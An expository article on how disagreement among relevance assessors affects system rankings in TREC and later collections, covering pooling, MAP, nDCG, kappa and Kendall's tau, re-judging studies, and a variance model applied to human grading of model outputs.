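# Assessor disagreement, pooled judgment and the stability of system rankings: from TREC to human grading of model outputs

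## How TREC builds a test collection and ranks systems

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that studies which documents a search system should return and in what order. Its best-known public evaluation is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992. Research groups run their search systems on the same documents and questions. Human assessors then read what the systems found and decide which documents are relevant, and NIST uses those decisions to rank the systems.

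Two careful assessors given the same question and the same newspaper articles will often disagree a great deal about which articles are relevant. This disagreement has little effect on how systems rank. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), Voorhees replaced one assessor's judgments with another's and found that the order of the systems barely changed. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues got the same result on a collection from 2019 in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025).

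The finding matters beyond search because people now grade the answers of AI models in a similar way, and they disagree too. Whether the resulting rankings are as stable as TREC's depends on easily overlooked details of the TREC procedure, mainly that a search system returns existing documents, while a language model writes a new text every time.

### Documents, topics and judgments

A test collection consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of topics (written statements of what somebody wants to know), and a set of relevance judgments recording which documents answer which topics. Researchers often call the judgments "qrels", short for query relevance. A run is one system's complete output for all the topics.

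The design goes back to Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, in the 1960s. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes how he built the second Cranfield collection. He took 1,400 documents, mostly from the reference lists of about 200 recent research papers, and asked each paper's author to write down the question the paper addressed and rate its references for relevance to that question. Students then checked every document against every question, which made the judgments complete. They sent anything new they found to the author for a ruling.

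Cleverdon controlled the judging so tightly because of a comparison of two library catalogues that Gull published in 1956. In that comparison, two groups had each decided for themselves what was relevant to 98 requests. One group read the requests more liberally than the other, and their judgments did not match. Cleverdon concluded that judging should be centralised, which was the first remedy for a problem that has existed since the method began.

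Voorhees and Harman report in *Overview of the Seventh Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-7)* that, since the third TREC, the person who writes a topic for the main search task has also judged which documents are relevant to it. A topic usually has a short title, a one-sentence description and a longer narrative that explains what counts as relevant. For example, under the narrative for topic 396, "sick building syndrome", documents about illnesses caused by asbestos or air conditioning are relevant, but documents about work-related complaints that the building did not cause, such as carpal tunnel syndrome, are not.

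Even with such a narrative, assessors must rely heavily on their own judgment. In the classic TREC task, they make a yes-or-no decision and are instructed to accept a document if any piece of it is relevant, however small. Sanderson cites a later re-examination of 38 topics from TREC-7 and TREC-8, in which Sormunen found that about half of the "relevant" documents were only marginally relevant. A second reader might reject many of these.

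### Why complete judging became impossible

Cranfield had 1,400 documents and 225 topics, which makes 315,000 document-topic pairs to check, a tedious but feasible job for students. The TREC-8 collection of 1999 has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, or some 26 million pairs. At one pair a minute, a single assessor working full time would need more than two centuries to check them all.

*TREC*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that judging a random sample fails because relevant documents are so rare that a sample of reasonable size will contain almost none. For an average TREC-7 topic, NIST's assessors read 1,611 documents and found 93 relevant ones in a collection of roughly 528,000. A random sample of the same size would contain, on average, about 0.3 documents from those 93.

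Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed a better way to sample documents in 1975, which they called pooling. Several independent searches pick out documents, and assessors judge only those. The idea had limited effect at first, partly because somebody had to supply the searches. Sanderson credits Donna Harman and colleagues at NIST with seeing that research groups would do the searching for free if NIST offered them the documents and topics at little or no cost. In return, the groups got a test collection and a comparison with their rivals.

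### Pooling, step by step

Suppose three systems have each submitted a run for one topic. The first four documents in each run are as follows.

| Rank | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 | d2 | d5 |
| 2 | d2 | d4 | d2 |
| 3 | d3 | d1 | d4 |
| 4 | d5 | d9 | d8 |

The organisers first choose a depth, here 3, and take the top three documents from every run. The runs overlap, so the nine places in the table contain only five different documents, d1 to d5, which form the pool. The assessor reads them in order of their identifiers, so that a document's rank cannot influence the decision, and judges each one once, even d2, which all three systems returned. Suppose the assessor judges d1, d2 and d5 relevant and d3 and d4 not relevant. Those five labels are the judgment set for the topic.

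Scoring then uses the labels for every run, at every rank. Run A has d5 in fourth place, below the pooling depth, but d5 entered the pool through run C, so run A gets credit for it. Nobody has read d8 or d9, so TREC counts them as not relevant.

That last step is a bold assumption. The argument for it is that search systems rank the documents most likely to be relevant first, so the top ranks of enough good and varied systems should include most of the relevant documents. Variety does seem to matter. In TREC-7, 24% of the relevant documents were found only by manual runs, in which a person helped with the searching. Researchers have run separate experiments to test whether the assumption is fair to a system tested after the pool has closed.

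TREC-8 shows the scale of this process, and Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) give the figures in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* Forty-one participants submitted 129 runs, and NIST pooled 71 of them to depth 100. If no two runs had shared a document, each topic's pool would have held 7,100 documents. The pools actually held between 1,046 and 2,992, and about 1,740 on average, because systems tend to retrieve many of the same documents. Assessors judged 86,830 topic-document pairs in all, about one in 300 of the 26 million possible.

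### From labels to scores

A program can use the labels to score any run on many measures. The standard TREC scoring program reports about 85 numbers for each run, and four of them come up repeatedly.

Precision at 10 is the fraction of a system's first ten documents that are relevant. It is easy to understand, but it does not count documents below rank ten or adjust for how many relevant documents exist. A system therefore cannot score above 0.6 on a topic with only six relevant documents.

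Average precision takes the whole ranking into account. It is the sum of the precision values at the rank of each relevant document, divided by R, the number of known relevant documents for the topic. A relevant document that the system missed adds zero. In the example, R is 3. Run B has d2 at rank 1, where precision is 1/1, and d1 at rank 3, where it is 2/3. If run B never returns d5, its average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3, or about 0.56. Calculated the same way, run A scores 0.92, and run C scores 0.67 if it never returns d1. The order on this topic is therefore A, C, B.

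Mean average precision, or MAP, is the mean of these values over all topics, with every topic counting equally. TREC's classic rankings usually order systems by MAP. The best run in TREC-8 had a MAP of 0.47, the best fully automatic run 0.33, and a run in the middle of the field 0.26.

Mean reciprocal rank suits searches where one good document is enough. Each topic's score is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, so a topic scores 1/3 if that document is at rank 3. The measure is the average of these scores over topics.

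The fourth measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), handles labels with more than two grades. It adds up the documents' grades, each reduced by a discount that grows with the logarithm of the document's rank, then divides the sum by the sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. In Sanderson's example, with grades from 0 to 2, a system that returns documents graded 2, 1, 2, 0, 1 scores about 0.9, and one that returns the same grades in the order 1, 0, 2, 1, 2 scores about 0.7.

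### Agreement on labels

Everything above depends on one assessor's labels for each topic. To find out how much that matters, researchers need to measure how far two assessors agree. Simple percentage agreement is a poor measure because most documents in a pool are plainly irrelevant, and two assessors can easily agree on those.

Studies of TREC therefore tend to report overlap: the number of documents that all assessors call relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. It leaves out the documents that everybody rejects. Another common choice is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If P(A) is the observed rate of agreement and P(E) the rate expected by chance, then

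kappa = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Assessing relevance*, a section of a 2008 textbook from Cambridge University Press, gives an example with two judges and 400 documents. The judges agree that 300 documents are relevant and 70 are not. Only the first judge accepts another 20, and only the second accepts the remaining 10. They agree on 370 of 400, so the observed agreement, P(A), is 0.925. The first judge accepts 80% of the documents and the second 77.5%, so their expected chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.775 + 0.2 × 0.225 = 0.665. Kappa is therefore 0.776. The textbook averages the two judges' rates before computing chance agreement, while Cohen's kappa keeps them separate, but here the result is the same to three decimals. The overlap, which is the number of documents both judges accept divided by the number at least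 one accepts, is 300/330, or 0.91.

Those judges accepted most of what they saw, unlike TREC assessors. Suppose two assessors judge a pool of 1,611 documents, the average size in TREC-7, and each accepts 93, with only 47 in common. They agree on 94% of the documents, but their kappa is about 0.48 and their overlap is 0.34. All three numbers correctly describe the same pair of assessors, which matters when a report of human grading gives only one of them.

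### Agreement on rankings

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the same systems agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1.

Suppose five systems rank V, W, X, Y, Z under one assessor's labels and V, X, W, Y, Z under another's. Five systems make ten pairs. Nine pairs keep their order and one, W and X, is reversed, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

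With five systems, the smallest possible change lowers tau by 0.2, so no value between 0.8 and 1 can occur unless there are ties. The 129 runs of TREC-8 form 8,256 pairs, and a tau of 0.9 means that about 413 of them, or 5%, have changed order. The same value can therefore describe rather different situations, as Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin warn. They also point out that tau gives a swap between two practically equal systems the same weight as any other. It also gives the same weight to swaps at the top of the table, where most readers look, and swaps at the bottom.

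As a reference point for interpreting tau, Voorhees and Harman ranked the automatic runs of TREC-7 by precision at 10 and by MAP, using the same judgments for both, and the two rankings had a tau of 0.79.

Overlap and tau measure different things, and either can be high while the other is low. Imagine three systems that each return ten documents, with none in common. A lenient assessor accepts eight documents from the first system, six from the second and four from the third. A strict assessor accepts only half of those same documents, leaving four, three and two. The overlap is only 9/18, or 0.5, but tau is 1 because both assessors put the systems in the same order.

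Suppose an assessor accepts five documents from one system and four from another. A second assessor agrees on all but two of the first system's documents, which he rejects, leaving that system with three accepted documents to the other's four. The ranking has reversed, even though the overlap between the assessors is fairly high at 7/9, or 0.78.

Overlap counts disputed documents regardless of which system retrieved them, while a ranking depends only on the differences between systems. An assessor who marks every system down equally leaves the order unchanged, but even a mild disagreement can reverse it if it falls on one system's documents. Figures compared by Parry and colleagues show that overlap and ranking stability are only loosely related in practice. Voorhees's experiment had an overlap of 0.36 and a tau of 0.890, while their own had an overlap of only 0.15 and a tau of 0.897. The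 level of agreement between graders therefore doesn't establish whether a ranking is reliable.

### What the pool provides

A pool does two jobs. The first is to make judging affordable, by cutting millions of possible decisions down to some tens of thousands.

Every document in the pool has a permanent identifier, and the assessor's label attaches to that identifier. Voorhees shows in *Building Reusable Test Collections* that an entry in the judgment set needs only a topic number, a document identifier and the label. The entry does not record which system found the document, because scoring does not depend on it. In TREC-8, 58 of the 129 runs contributed nothing to the pools, but NIST could still score them by looking up their documents in the judgment set. If somebody adds a fourth system to the small example above and it ranks d2 first, d2 already has a label, so no one has to read it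 again.

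## Experiments that change the assessor

The most direct way to find out whether a ranking depends on its assessor is to have other people judge the same documents for the same topics. Researchers then rescore the same runs with the new labels and compare the two rankings. Such studies are rare because someone has to pay for the judging twice. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) found only seven in half a century of retrieval testing.

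### Small collections, 1968 to 1996

Lesk and Salton (1968), in *Relevance assessments and retrieval system evaluation*, ran SMART, an experimental search system, on 1,268 library science abstracts. Eight people wrote 48 queries in total and judged which abstracts were relevant to their own. Each then judged the abstracts for six queries written by others, so every query had two sets of judgments. The overlap between the two sets was only about 0.30.

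Lesk and Salton then scored three retrieval techniques with four judgment sets: the query authors' labels, the second readers' labels, the documents that both judged relevant, and the documents that at least one judged relevant. The techniques ranked in the same order each time. That is encouraging, but three techniques give only three pairs to compare, and if the gaps between them were wide, changing the judgments was unlikely to change the order.

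Saracevic describes a harder test that Cleverdon ran in 1970 on his Cranfield collection. Three aerodynamics specialists re-judged documents for 42 questions, and Cleverdon used their judgments to rank 19 indexing languages (ways of describing documents so that people can find them). The rank correlations with the original order were 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94. In 1979 Kazhdan compared one expert's judgments with those of a group of thirty for 60 electrical engineering queries. The order of seven document representations stayed the same with one exception.

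Burgin's 1992 study used a collection of 1,239 documents about cystic fibrosis, with four sets of judgments for each of 100 queries. The judgments came from the query's author, other researchers, postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. Saracevic gives the agreement between the sets as 40%, while Parry and colleagues list it as 0.49. Burgin compared six document representations and found no noticeable differences in their performance when he averaged over all 100 queries, but he found many for individual queries.

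In 1996, Wallis and Thom compared two retrieval techniques on seven computer science queries, using three sets of judgments. The two techniques had close scores with every set, and which one scored higher depended on the set. This is unsurprising with so few queries and such a small gap, but it shows that rankings don't always stay as stable as they did in the other studies.

### Voorhees's experiment on TREC-4

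TREC offered many more systems to compare. Voorhees presented the first version of her experiment at a conference in 1998 and published the full paper in 2000. She used the 33 full-collection runs from the main task of TREC-4 (1995).

After each topic's author had judged its pool, two other NIST assessors independently judged documents from the same pool. To limit the work, they read at most 200 documents that the author had judged relevant and 200 that the author had judged not relevant, picked at random where there were more. According to *Experiment 1*, a NIST slide about the study, there were 14 assessors, some of whom judged more topics than others. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), a re-analysis of the same data, explains that only 48 of the 49 topics were used because one of the new assessors found no relevant documents for topic 214. Calculating average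 precision from those judgments would have required dividing by zero.

Each of the 48 topics thus had labels from three assessors. A judgment set uses one assessor's labels for each topic, and the choice for one topic doesn't restrict the choice for another, so there are 3^48 possible sets, or about 8 × 10^22. NIST might have ended up with any of them if it had assigned the topics differently.

Nobody can score 33 runs against all 3^48 combinations of judgments, so Voorhees sampled them. *26-Sep Voorhees. Variations in relevance judgments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2013), a reader's notes on the paper, gives the sample as 100,000 judgment sets. The reader also objects to the figure of 3^48, because Voorhees built two more sets for every topic, a union set that counts a document as relevant if any of the three assessors accepted it and an intersection set that requires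 all three to accept it. With five options per topic, there would be 5^48 combinations. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't affect the result, because the precision of an average depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of possible combinations.

The union set is more lenient than any of the three assessors and the intersection set is stricter, so together they test whether the system ranking stays stable when the number of documents judged relevant changes greatly.

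The mean Kendall's tau between rankings from different judgment sets was 0.938. Thirty-three runs form 528 pairs, so on average about 16 pairs changed order. Another slide, NIST's *Consistency*, reports similar results for other query sets, measures and types of assessor, and for judgments by groups instead of individuals.

The absolute scores did change. In her lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees warns that a system's absolute score changes with the assessor and has no meaning by itself. Systems can be compared only when they are scored with the same labels, so a MAP of 0.30 under one assessor's labels can't be compared with a MAP of 0.27 under another's.

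### How far the TREC-4 assessors disagreed

On the documents the new assessors read, one had an overlap of 0.42 with the topic's author and the other had an overlap of 0.49. The overlap of all three was 0.30. A third opinion can only shrink the set of agreed documents and enlarge the disputed set, so a three-way overlap is never higher than any of the two-way overlaps.

Even these figures are probably too high. According to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, the new assessors read about 91% of the documents that the author had accepted, but only 14% of those the author had rejected. They therefore never saw most of the rejected documents that they would have accepted. In the re-analysis, extrapolating from the sample to the full pool lowers the two overlaps to 0.30 and 0.35.

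The sampling may also have made the ranking look more stable than it was. A rejected document that nobody read again counted as not relevant in every judgment set, so changing the assessor could not affect it. It is hard to tell how much this raised the tau of 0.938, but it is a reason to give weight to Voorhees's TREC-6 comparison, which used a second set of judgments produced in a completely different way.

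While preparing its TREC-6 entry, a University of Waterloo team judged more than 13,000 documents for the 50 topics. Its assessors found documents by entering queries and reading the top results, whereas NIST's assessors judged documents from a pool. The Waterloo assessors used three grades, and Voorhees counted the middle one, marginally relevant, as not relevant. The overlap between the Waterloo and NIST judgments was 0.33. *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, 2011) cites an average tau of 0.9 for this comparison, which covered 74 runs.

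Later papers quote a confusing variety of numbers for Voorhees's study, because they pick different comparisons from it.

| Comparison | Overlap | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-4, topic author and one new assessor | 0.42 | not separately given |
| TREC-4, topic author and the other new assessor | 0.49 | not separately given |
| TREC-4, all three assessors | 0.30 | 0.938 (mean over judgment sets) |
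| TREC-6, NIST and Waterloo | 0.33 | about 0.9 |
| "Voorhees" as Parry and colleagues list it | 0.36 | 0.890 |

The 0.890 in the last row almost certainly comes from TREC-6. It matches the figure that Scholer and colleagues cite and the bottom of the range of 0.89 to 0.95 that *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) gives for the two collections together. The source of the 0.36 overlap is less clear, because it matches none of the comparisons above. Elsewhere in their paper, Parry and colleagues put Voorhees's values at "around 0.4". The safest numbers to quote are 0.30 and 0.938 for TREC-4.

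### Re-judging a modern collection

By 2019 a typical test collection looked different. That year's TREC Deep Learning track took its topics from Bing's query logs, and its documents were about 8.8 million short passages from the web. The queries averaged eight words and had no narrative. Assessors chose among four grades: not relevant, related, highly relevant and perfectly relevant. Each of these changes gives two assessors more room to disagree.

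Parry and colleagues re-judged all 43 topics. They recruited eight retrieval researchers, assigned two to each topic and treated the original NIST assessor as a third. The new annotators read every passage that NIST had graded at least "related" and a sample of those it had graded not relevant, which came to about 1,125 passages per annotator. They knew that someone had graded the passages before, but not how.

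Agreement was poor, with a three-way overlap between 0.11 and 0.19 across the four pairs of annotators and an average of 0.15. Much of the gap between that average and Voorhees's higher figure comes from the four-grade scale, on which "related" against "highly relevant" counts as a disagreement. When Parry and colleagues reduced the same labels to relevant or not, the overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48. Their definition of overlap, common judgments divided by all judgments, also seems to give credit for shared rejections, which Voorhees's doesn't, so the two studies' overlaps are best not compared at all.

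The annotators' notes help explain the disagreement. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined someone who had an affected sibling and wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the speech disorder and the condition, and rejected nearly everything. "Dog day afternoon meaning" could be about a phrase or a film. Both readings are reasonable, and an old TREC-style narrative would have specified which one was intended.

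Giving annotators a fixed narrative might not have settled all of the disagreement. In a small follow-up, Parry and colleagues took three queries with low, medium and high agreement, fixed two narratives for each, and gave half the annotators one narrative and half the other. Agreement still depended mostly on which query people were judging. They concluded that ambiguity in the query's own wording was the largest source of disagreement, but three queries are too few to establish that.

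The ranking of systems still changed little. Parry and colleagues scored the systems by nDCG on the first ten results (nDCG@10) and repeated Voorhees's procedure with 10,000 mixed judgment sets. The mean tau against the official ranking was 0.897. The mixed sets include some of the original assessor's labels, which pulls their rankings towards the official one. With labels from the new annotators only, the mean was 0.879. That is impressively close to what Voorhees found on newspaper articles, given that this collection has short queries, no narratives and four grades.

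### Which systems moved

A high average tau can hide large changes in rank for a few systems. Here, systems that match words mostly kept their ranks. The largest changes were among rankers that use a large language model to order passages, and smaller models trained to imitate them.

One example is RankGPT, which uses a GPT-4 model to reorder the results of a simpler search. The GPT-4o version dropped significantly in rank under the new labels when it reordered the results of BM25, a classic word-matching method. Its rank was steadier when it reordered the results of a neural search system. Comparisons between a language-model ranker and another neural ranker were also the most likely to show both a sizeable difference in score and frequent changes of order.

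Parry and colleagues suspect that the field has fitted its systems to the opinions of one set of assessors. Researchers have tested on this collection hundreds of times, kept what scored well and trained new models on the output of the best systems. If they are right, some of the apparent progress consists of learning what particular NIST assessors liked in 2019, and it would disappear with a new assessor.

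The evidence for overfitting is suggestive at best. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on the output of larger ones, often rose in rank under the new labels, which is the opposite of what we would expect from overfitting. Parry and colleagues also suggest that RankGPT may have fallen because such rankers are sensitive to the order in which they receive the passages, so a poor starting order hurts them. The language-model rankers were certainly less stable than the rest, but the cause is still unclear.

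### A human ceiling

Parry and colleagues also used the same data to test the new annotators as if they were search systems, since an annotator who has graded every passage for a topic has in effect ranked them. They sorted the passages by the new grades and scored the resulting order against the original assessor's labels.

The human ranking scored an nDCG@10 of 0.81 (plus or minus about 0.05) when the two annotators' grades were averaged, 0.79 with the higher of the two grades, and 0.76 with the lower. The best search systems, RankGPT and RankZephyr with a strong first-stage search, scored between 0.78 and 0.80, so the collection could no longer be used to distinguish them from people.

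A score of 1 means reproducing one assessor's preferences exactly, so a system at 0.80 may have little useful improvement left to make. If careful people who read the passages reach only 0.81, a system that scores 0.90 is predicting that assessor's opinions better than other people can, and it isn't obvious that this helps anyone else who types in the query. Parry and colleagues therefore suggest that the collection is nearly past its usefulness for comparing the top systems.

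The ceiling applies to the first ten results. Among the first hundred, the averaged human ranking contained 86% of the relevant passages and the language-model rankers only 67%, so there was still much room to find more. The comparison favored the human rankings, because they covered a small set of passages in which relevant ones were common. Discarding the passages that the annotators had not read raised RankZephyr's nDCG@10 only from 0.75 to 0.77 and left its share of relevant passages unchanged.

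### A case with much lower correlations

*Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2023) reports a re-judging exercise with less reassuring results. The track's systems received topics in English and searched news articles in Chinese, Persian or Russian. A second NIST assessor re-judged the pools for 12 Chinese, 8 Persian and 8 Russian topics. The overlaps below are calculated from the paper's label counts, with the two upper grades counted as relevant.

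| | Chinese | Persian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics re-judged | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Runs | 52 | 60 | 60 |
| Overlap | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Cohen's kappa, relevant or not | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Tau, MAP | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Tau, nDCG on the first 20 results | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Tau, share of relevant documents in the first 100 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The official and second Persian assessors agreed on few relevant documents. The official assessors accepted 90, and the second assessors accepted 11 of those and 36 others. The system rankings from the two sets of judgments had a tau of 0.65, so about 17% of system pairs changed order, compared with 3% in Voorhees's TREC-4 experiment.

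Lawrie and colleagues conclude that the order of systems may not change much with a different assessor. The Chinese figures support this conclusion, but the Persian figures support it less well. They point out that so few topics leave more room for random variation, which is surely part of the explanation. An assessor who is unusually strict on one topic affects the results much more when there are eight topics than when there are 48.

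However, the number of topics and the level of agreement can't fully explain how stable the rankings are. The Russian assessors agreed about as well as the Chinese ones, but their system rankings were clearly less stable, especially when systems were ranked by the share of relevant documents they found. The difference in the number of topics was modest, with 8 for Russian and 12 for Chinese. Which systems had retrieved the disputed documents may have mattered more, but the published correlations aren't enough to tell.

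### Who can replace the assessor?

Voorhees's new assessors on TREC-4 were NIST assessors like the originals, and Parry's were retrieval researchers. Anyone who wants to save money will ask whether people without such backgrounds can judge relevance too.

*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) divided judges into three classes. Gold judges were task experts who had written the topics, silver judges were task experts who had not, and bronze judges were neither experts nor topic authors. The study used 33 topics from a TREC track on search within organisations, and all three groups disagreed a good deal about individual documents.

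In this experiment, another expert (a silver judge) could replace the topic's author (a gold judge) with little effect on the rankings, but an outsider (a bronze judge) was only a rough substitute. Palotti and colleagues quote the correlations for two measures that estimate average precision and nDCG from a sample of labels. Tau was 0.96 and 0.94 between gold and silver judges, and 0.73 and 0.66 between gold and bronze judges. Bailey and colleagues describe the differences in scores and rankings as "consistent but small", and allow bronze judges as substitutes with some caution. But at a tau of 0.66, one pair of systems in six changes places, which seems more than a small difference.

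Palotti and colleagues ran a similar test on medical questions. Their topics came from people who had seen pictures or videos of a condition, such as ringworm, and typed what they might search for. Medical students paid 20 euros an hour had made the official judgments. Unpaid medical students then judged many of the same documents as a class exercise, and so did volunteers without medical training. The test covered 44 queries and 42 runs.

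| Official labels compared with | Tau, precision at 10 | Tau, MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid medical students | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Volunteers without medical training | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Random labels (mean of 1,000 trials) | 0.42 | 0.60 |

In the last row, labels assigned at random still produced a MAP ranking with a tau of 0.60 against the official one. The unpaid students, who had read the documents, reached 0.64. In this collection, a tau in the 0.60s was therefore scarcely better than no judging at all, though it may sound like moderate agreement. The random baseline will differ in other collections, so this one can't be applied to the Persian figures in NeuCLIR, for which nobody reported a baseline.

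The paid and unpaid students were all studying medicine, so expertise alone doesn't explain the result. Palotti and colleagues noticed that the paid students judged whether a page would help to reach the right diagnosis, while the unpaid students judged whether it matched the words of the query. Matching words is an easier task, and the unpaid students worked without training and under strict time limits.

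When one paid student's labels replaced another's, tau stayed between 0.90 and 0.95. This adds little support to Voorhees's finding, because only 13 of the 66 queries had two paid assessors. Both rankings used the same labels for the other 53, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

### Assessors who contradict themselves

Some of the disagreement between two assessors would appear even if one assessor judged the same documents twice. Scholer and colleagues measured this inconsistency without asking anyone to judge again. They used the many duplicates in TREC's collections, such as news stories that an agency sent out twice and web pages that appear on several sites. When two near-identical documents are in the same pool, the same assessor judges both, often without noticing.

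Scholer and colleagues found that when an assessor had accepted at least one document in a pair, the same assessor had rejected the other in 15 to 19% of cases, depending on the collection. With three grades instead of two, up to 24% of pairs received different labels. Because the two-grade count excludes pairs in which the assessor rejected both documents, it is equivalent to an overlap of 0.81 to 0.85 between an assessor's own judgments. The overlap between two TREC-4 assessors was 0.42 to 0.49 at best. Carelessness and changes of mind therefore account for part of the disagreement between people, but a large part must come from real differences of opinion.

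Assessors were less consistent when more time passed between their judgments of the two documents in a pair. In TREC-6, an average of 133 other documents separated the members of an inconsistent pair, compared with 32 for a consistent pair. Similar documents in between seemed to remind assessors of their earlier decision. Assessors were also more likely to accept a document if they had accepted the previous one. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, later found similar effects among crowd workers, whose labels varied with fatigue, the time of day and the day of the week.

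Scholer and colleagues also split each topic's relevant documents into those judged early and those judged late, and ranked the systems separately by each half. The tau between the two rankings ranged from 0.40 to 0.70. In TREC-8, three systems were in the top ten of both. For TREC 2006, the early and late halves gave a tau of 0.61, while random splits of the labels gave at least 0.76, so the halves differed by more than chance.

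The experiment can't establish that an assessor's drifting standards do more damage than a change of assessor. In the older collections, assessors read documents in order of identifier, and the identifiers begin with the name of the news source. The early half therefore contains more Associated Press stories and the late half more from the *Los Angeles Times*, as Scholer and colleagues acknowledge. A system that does well on one source could produce the same pattern even if the assessor's standards stayed the same.

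### Stable and correct are different things

Experiments that replace one assessor with another change only whose opinion is used. A high tau therefore shows that the ranking is robust to a change of opinion among people trying to answer roughly the same question, but not that the ranking they share is correct.

If all the assessors on a project are in a hurry and accept any page that repeats the words of the query, a system that matches words well will rank first whichever of them does the judging. Re-judging will then produce a very high tau. Palotti's unpaid students shared a very similar habit, which was discovered only because another group had judged the same pages with the diagnosis in mind.

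In 2001, Voorhees studied the web topics of TREC-9, for which assessors had marked some pages as relevant and others as highly relevant. The systems that were best at finding highly relevant pages were not the ones that were best at finding relevant pages in general. Saracevic thinks this contradicts her earlier finding. The two findings seem compatible, because rankings can stay stable when different people judge relevance, as in the earlier study, and still change when the criterion for relevance becomes stricter, as it did here.

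The right question depends on what people want from a search system, and extra assessors can't decide that. Stephen Harter, a critic of TREC-style testing, complained in 1996 that the early re-judging studies had little to do with real users. Voorhees answers this kind of criticism by pointing to techniques that did well on test collections and then improved search systems in everyday use. This evidence, which has to come from outside the collection, is a better argument that the rankings are correct than any value of tau.

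## Why disagreement can leave a ranking intact: models and simulations

Re-judging experiments have established that a system ranking usually stays much the same when the assessors change. The experiments don't show why, and they can't be used to predict when the ranking will change, as it partly did for the Persian topics in NeuCLIR. A simple statistical model helps with both questions.

Statisticians who study school examinations use models of this kind because a pupil's mark depends on the questions and the examiner as well as on the pupil. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites Bodoff and Li's 2007 argument that researchers asking how far a retrieval result generalises should consider the choice of assessor as well as the choice of topics. The usual significance tests treat only the topics as a source of chance variation.

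### A score as a sum of effects

Suppose a grader scores one system's answer to one prompt. The model writes the score as

score = overall mean + system + prompt + grader + (system by prompt) + (grader by system) + (prompt by grader) + residual.

The evaluation is meant to measure the system effect. The prompt effect is positive for easy prompts and negative for hard ones. The grader effect is severity, so a harsh grader marks every system down by the same amount.

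The terms in brackets are interactions, effects that depend on two things together. A system that is unusually good at chemistry questions has a positive system-by-prompt effect on those questions. A grader who likes short answers and gives a terse system extra credit on every prompt shows a grader-by-system effect, or taste. A chemist who is strict only about chemistry has a prompt-by-grader effect. The residual covers everything else, including slips and moods. Apart from the system's own effect, the model treats all these effects as independent random draws that average zero, with a separate variance for each type.

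For TREC, the prompts are topics, the graders are assessors and the score is a measure such as average precision. The sum only approximates these scores, because a strict assessor tends to shrink the gaps between systems as well as lower their scores. But assessors do differ in severity. In Voorhees's TREC-4 data, the first of the two new assessors on each topic accepted an average of 17.3 more documents than the second.

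### Crossed design and separate panels

Suppose two systems, A and B, answer the same n prompts, which are divided equally among G graders. In a crossed design, whoever grades A's answer to a prompt also grades B's. Subtracting B's average score from A's then removes the prompt effects, grader severity and the prompt-by-grader effects, because both averages include them.

Three sources of error remain. The system-by-prompt effects and the residuals differ from prompt to prompt, so their variance shrinks in proportion to n. A grader's taste is the same on every prompt that he grades, so its variance shrinks only with the number of graders. Each source affects both systems independently, which doubles its variance in the difference. The result is

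variance (crossed) = 2(system-by-prompt variance)/n + 2(grader-by-system variance)/G + 2(residual variance)/n.

Severity doesn't appear in the formula, so harsh and lenient panels of graders will report different scores but should, on average, report the same gap between systems.

TREC uses a crossed design in which one assessor judges each topic. The assessor reads the whole pool, so the same person judges every system's documents by the same standards. A strict assessor therefore makes the topic harder for every system.

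Now suppose that G graders score system A and G different graders score system B. This happens whenever a company grades a new model and compares the result with scores that other people gave an older model last year. The severities no longer cancel, and

variance (separate panels) = variance (crossed) + 2(severity variance)/G.

More prompts can't reduce the added term, because a harsh grader is equally harsh on every prompt. Prompt-by-grader effects also stop cancelling and add 2(prompt-by-grader variance)/n, but this second term shrinks with more prompts. The example below omits it.

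### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Five graders, or five per system if the panels are separate, share 200 prompts, and the true gap between the systems is 0.3. The variances are 1 for the system-by-prompt interaction, 0.01 for the grader-by-system interaction, 0.25 for grader severity and 1 for the residual.

| Contribution to the variance of the difference | Crossed | Separate panels |
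|---|---|---|
| System by prompt: 2 × 1 / 200 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Grader by system: 2 × 0.01 / 5 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Residual: 2 × 1 / 200 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Severity: 2 × 0.25 / 5 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Total | 0.024 | 0.124 |
| Standard deviation | 0.155 | 0.352 |
| Chance of the right order | 97% | 80% |

The last row assumes normally distributed errors. The true gap is 1.94 standard deviations with the crossed design and 0.85 with separate panels. A normal variable is above the point 1.94 standard deviations below its mean 97% of the time.

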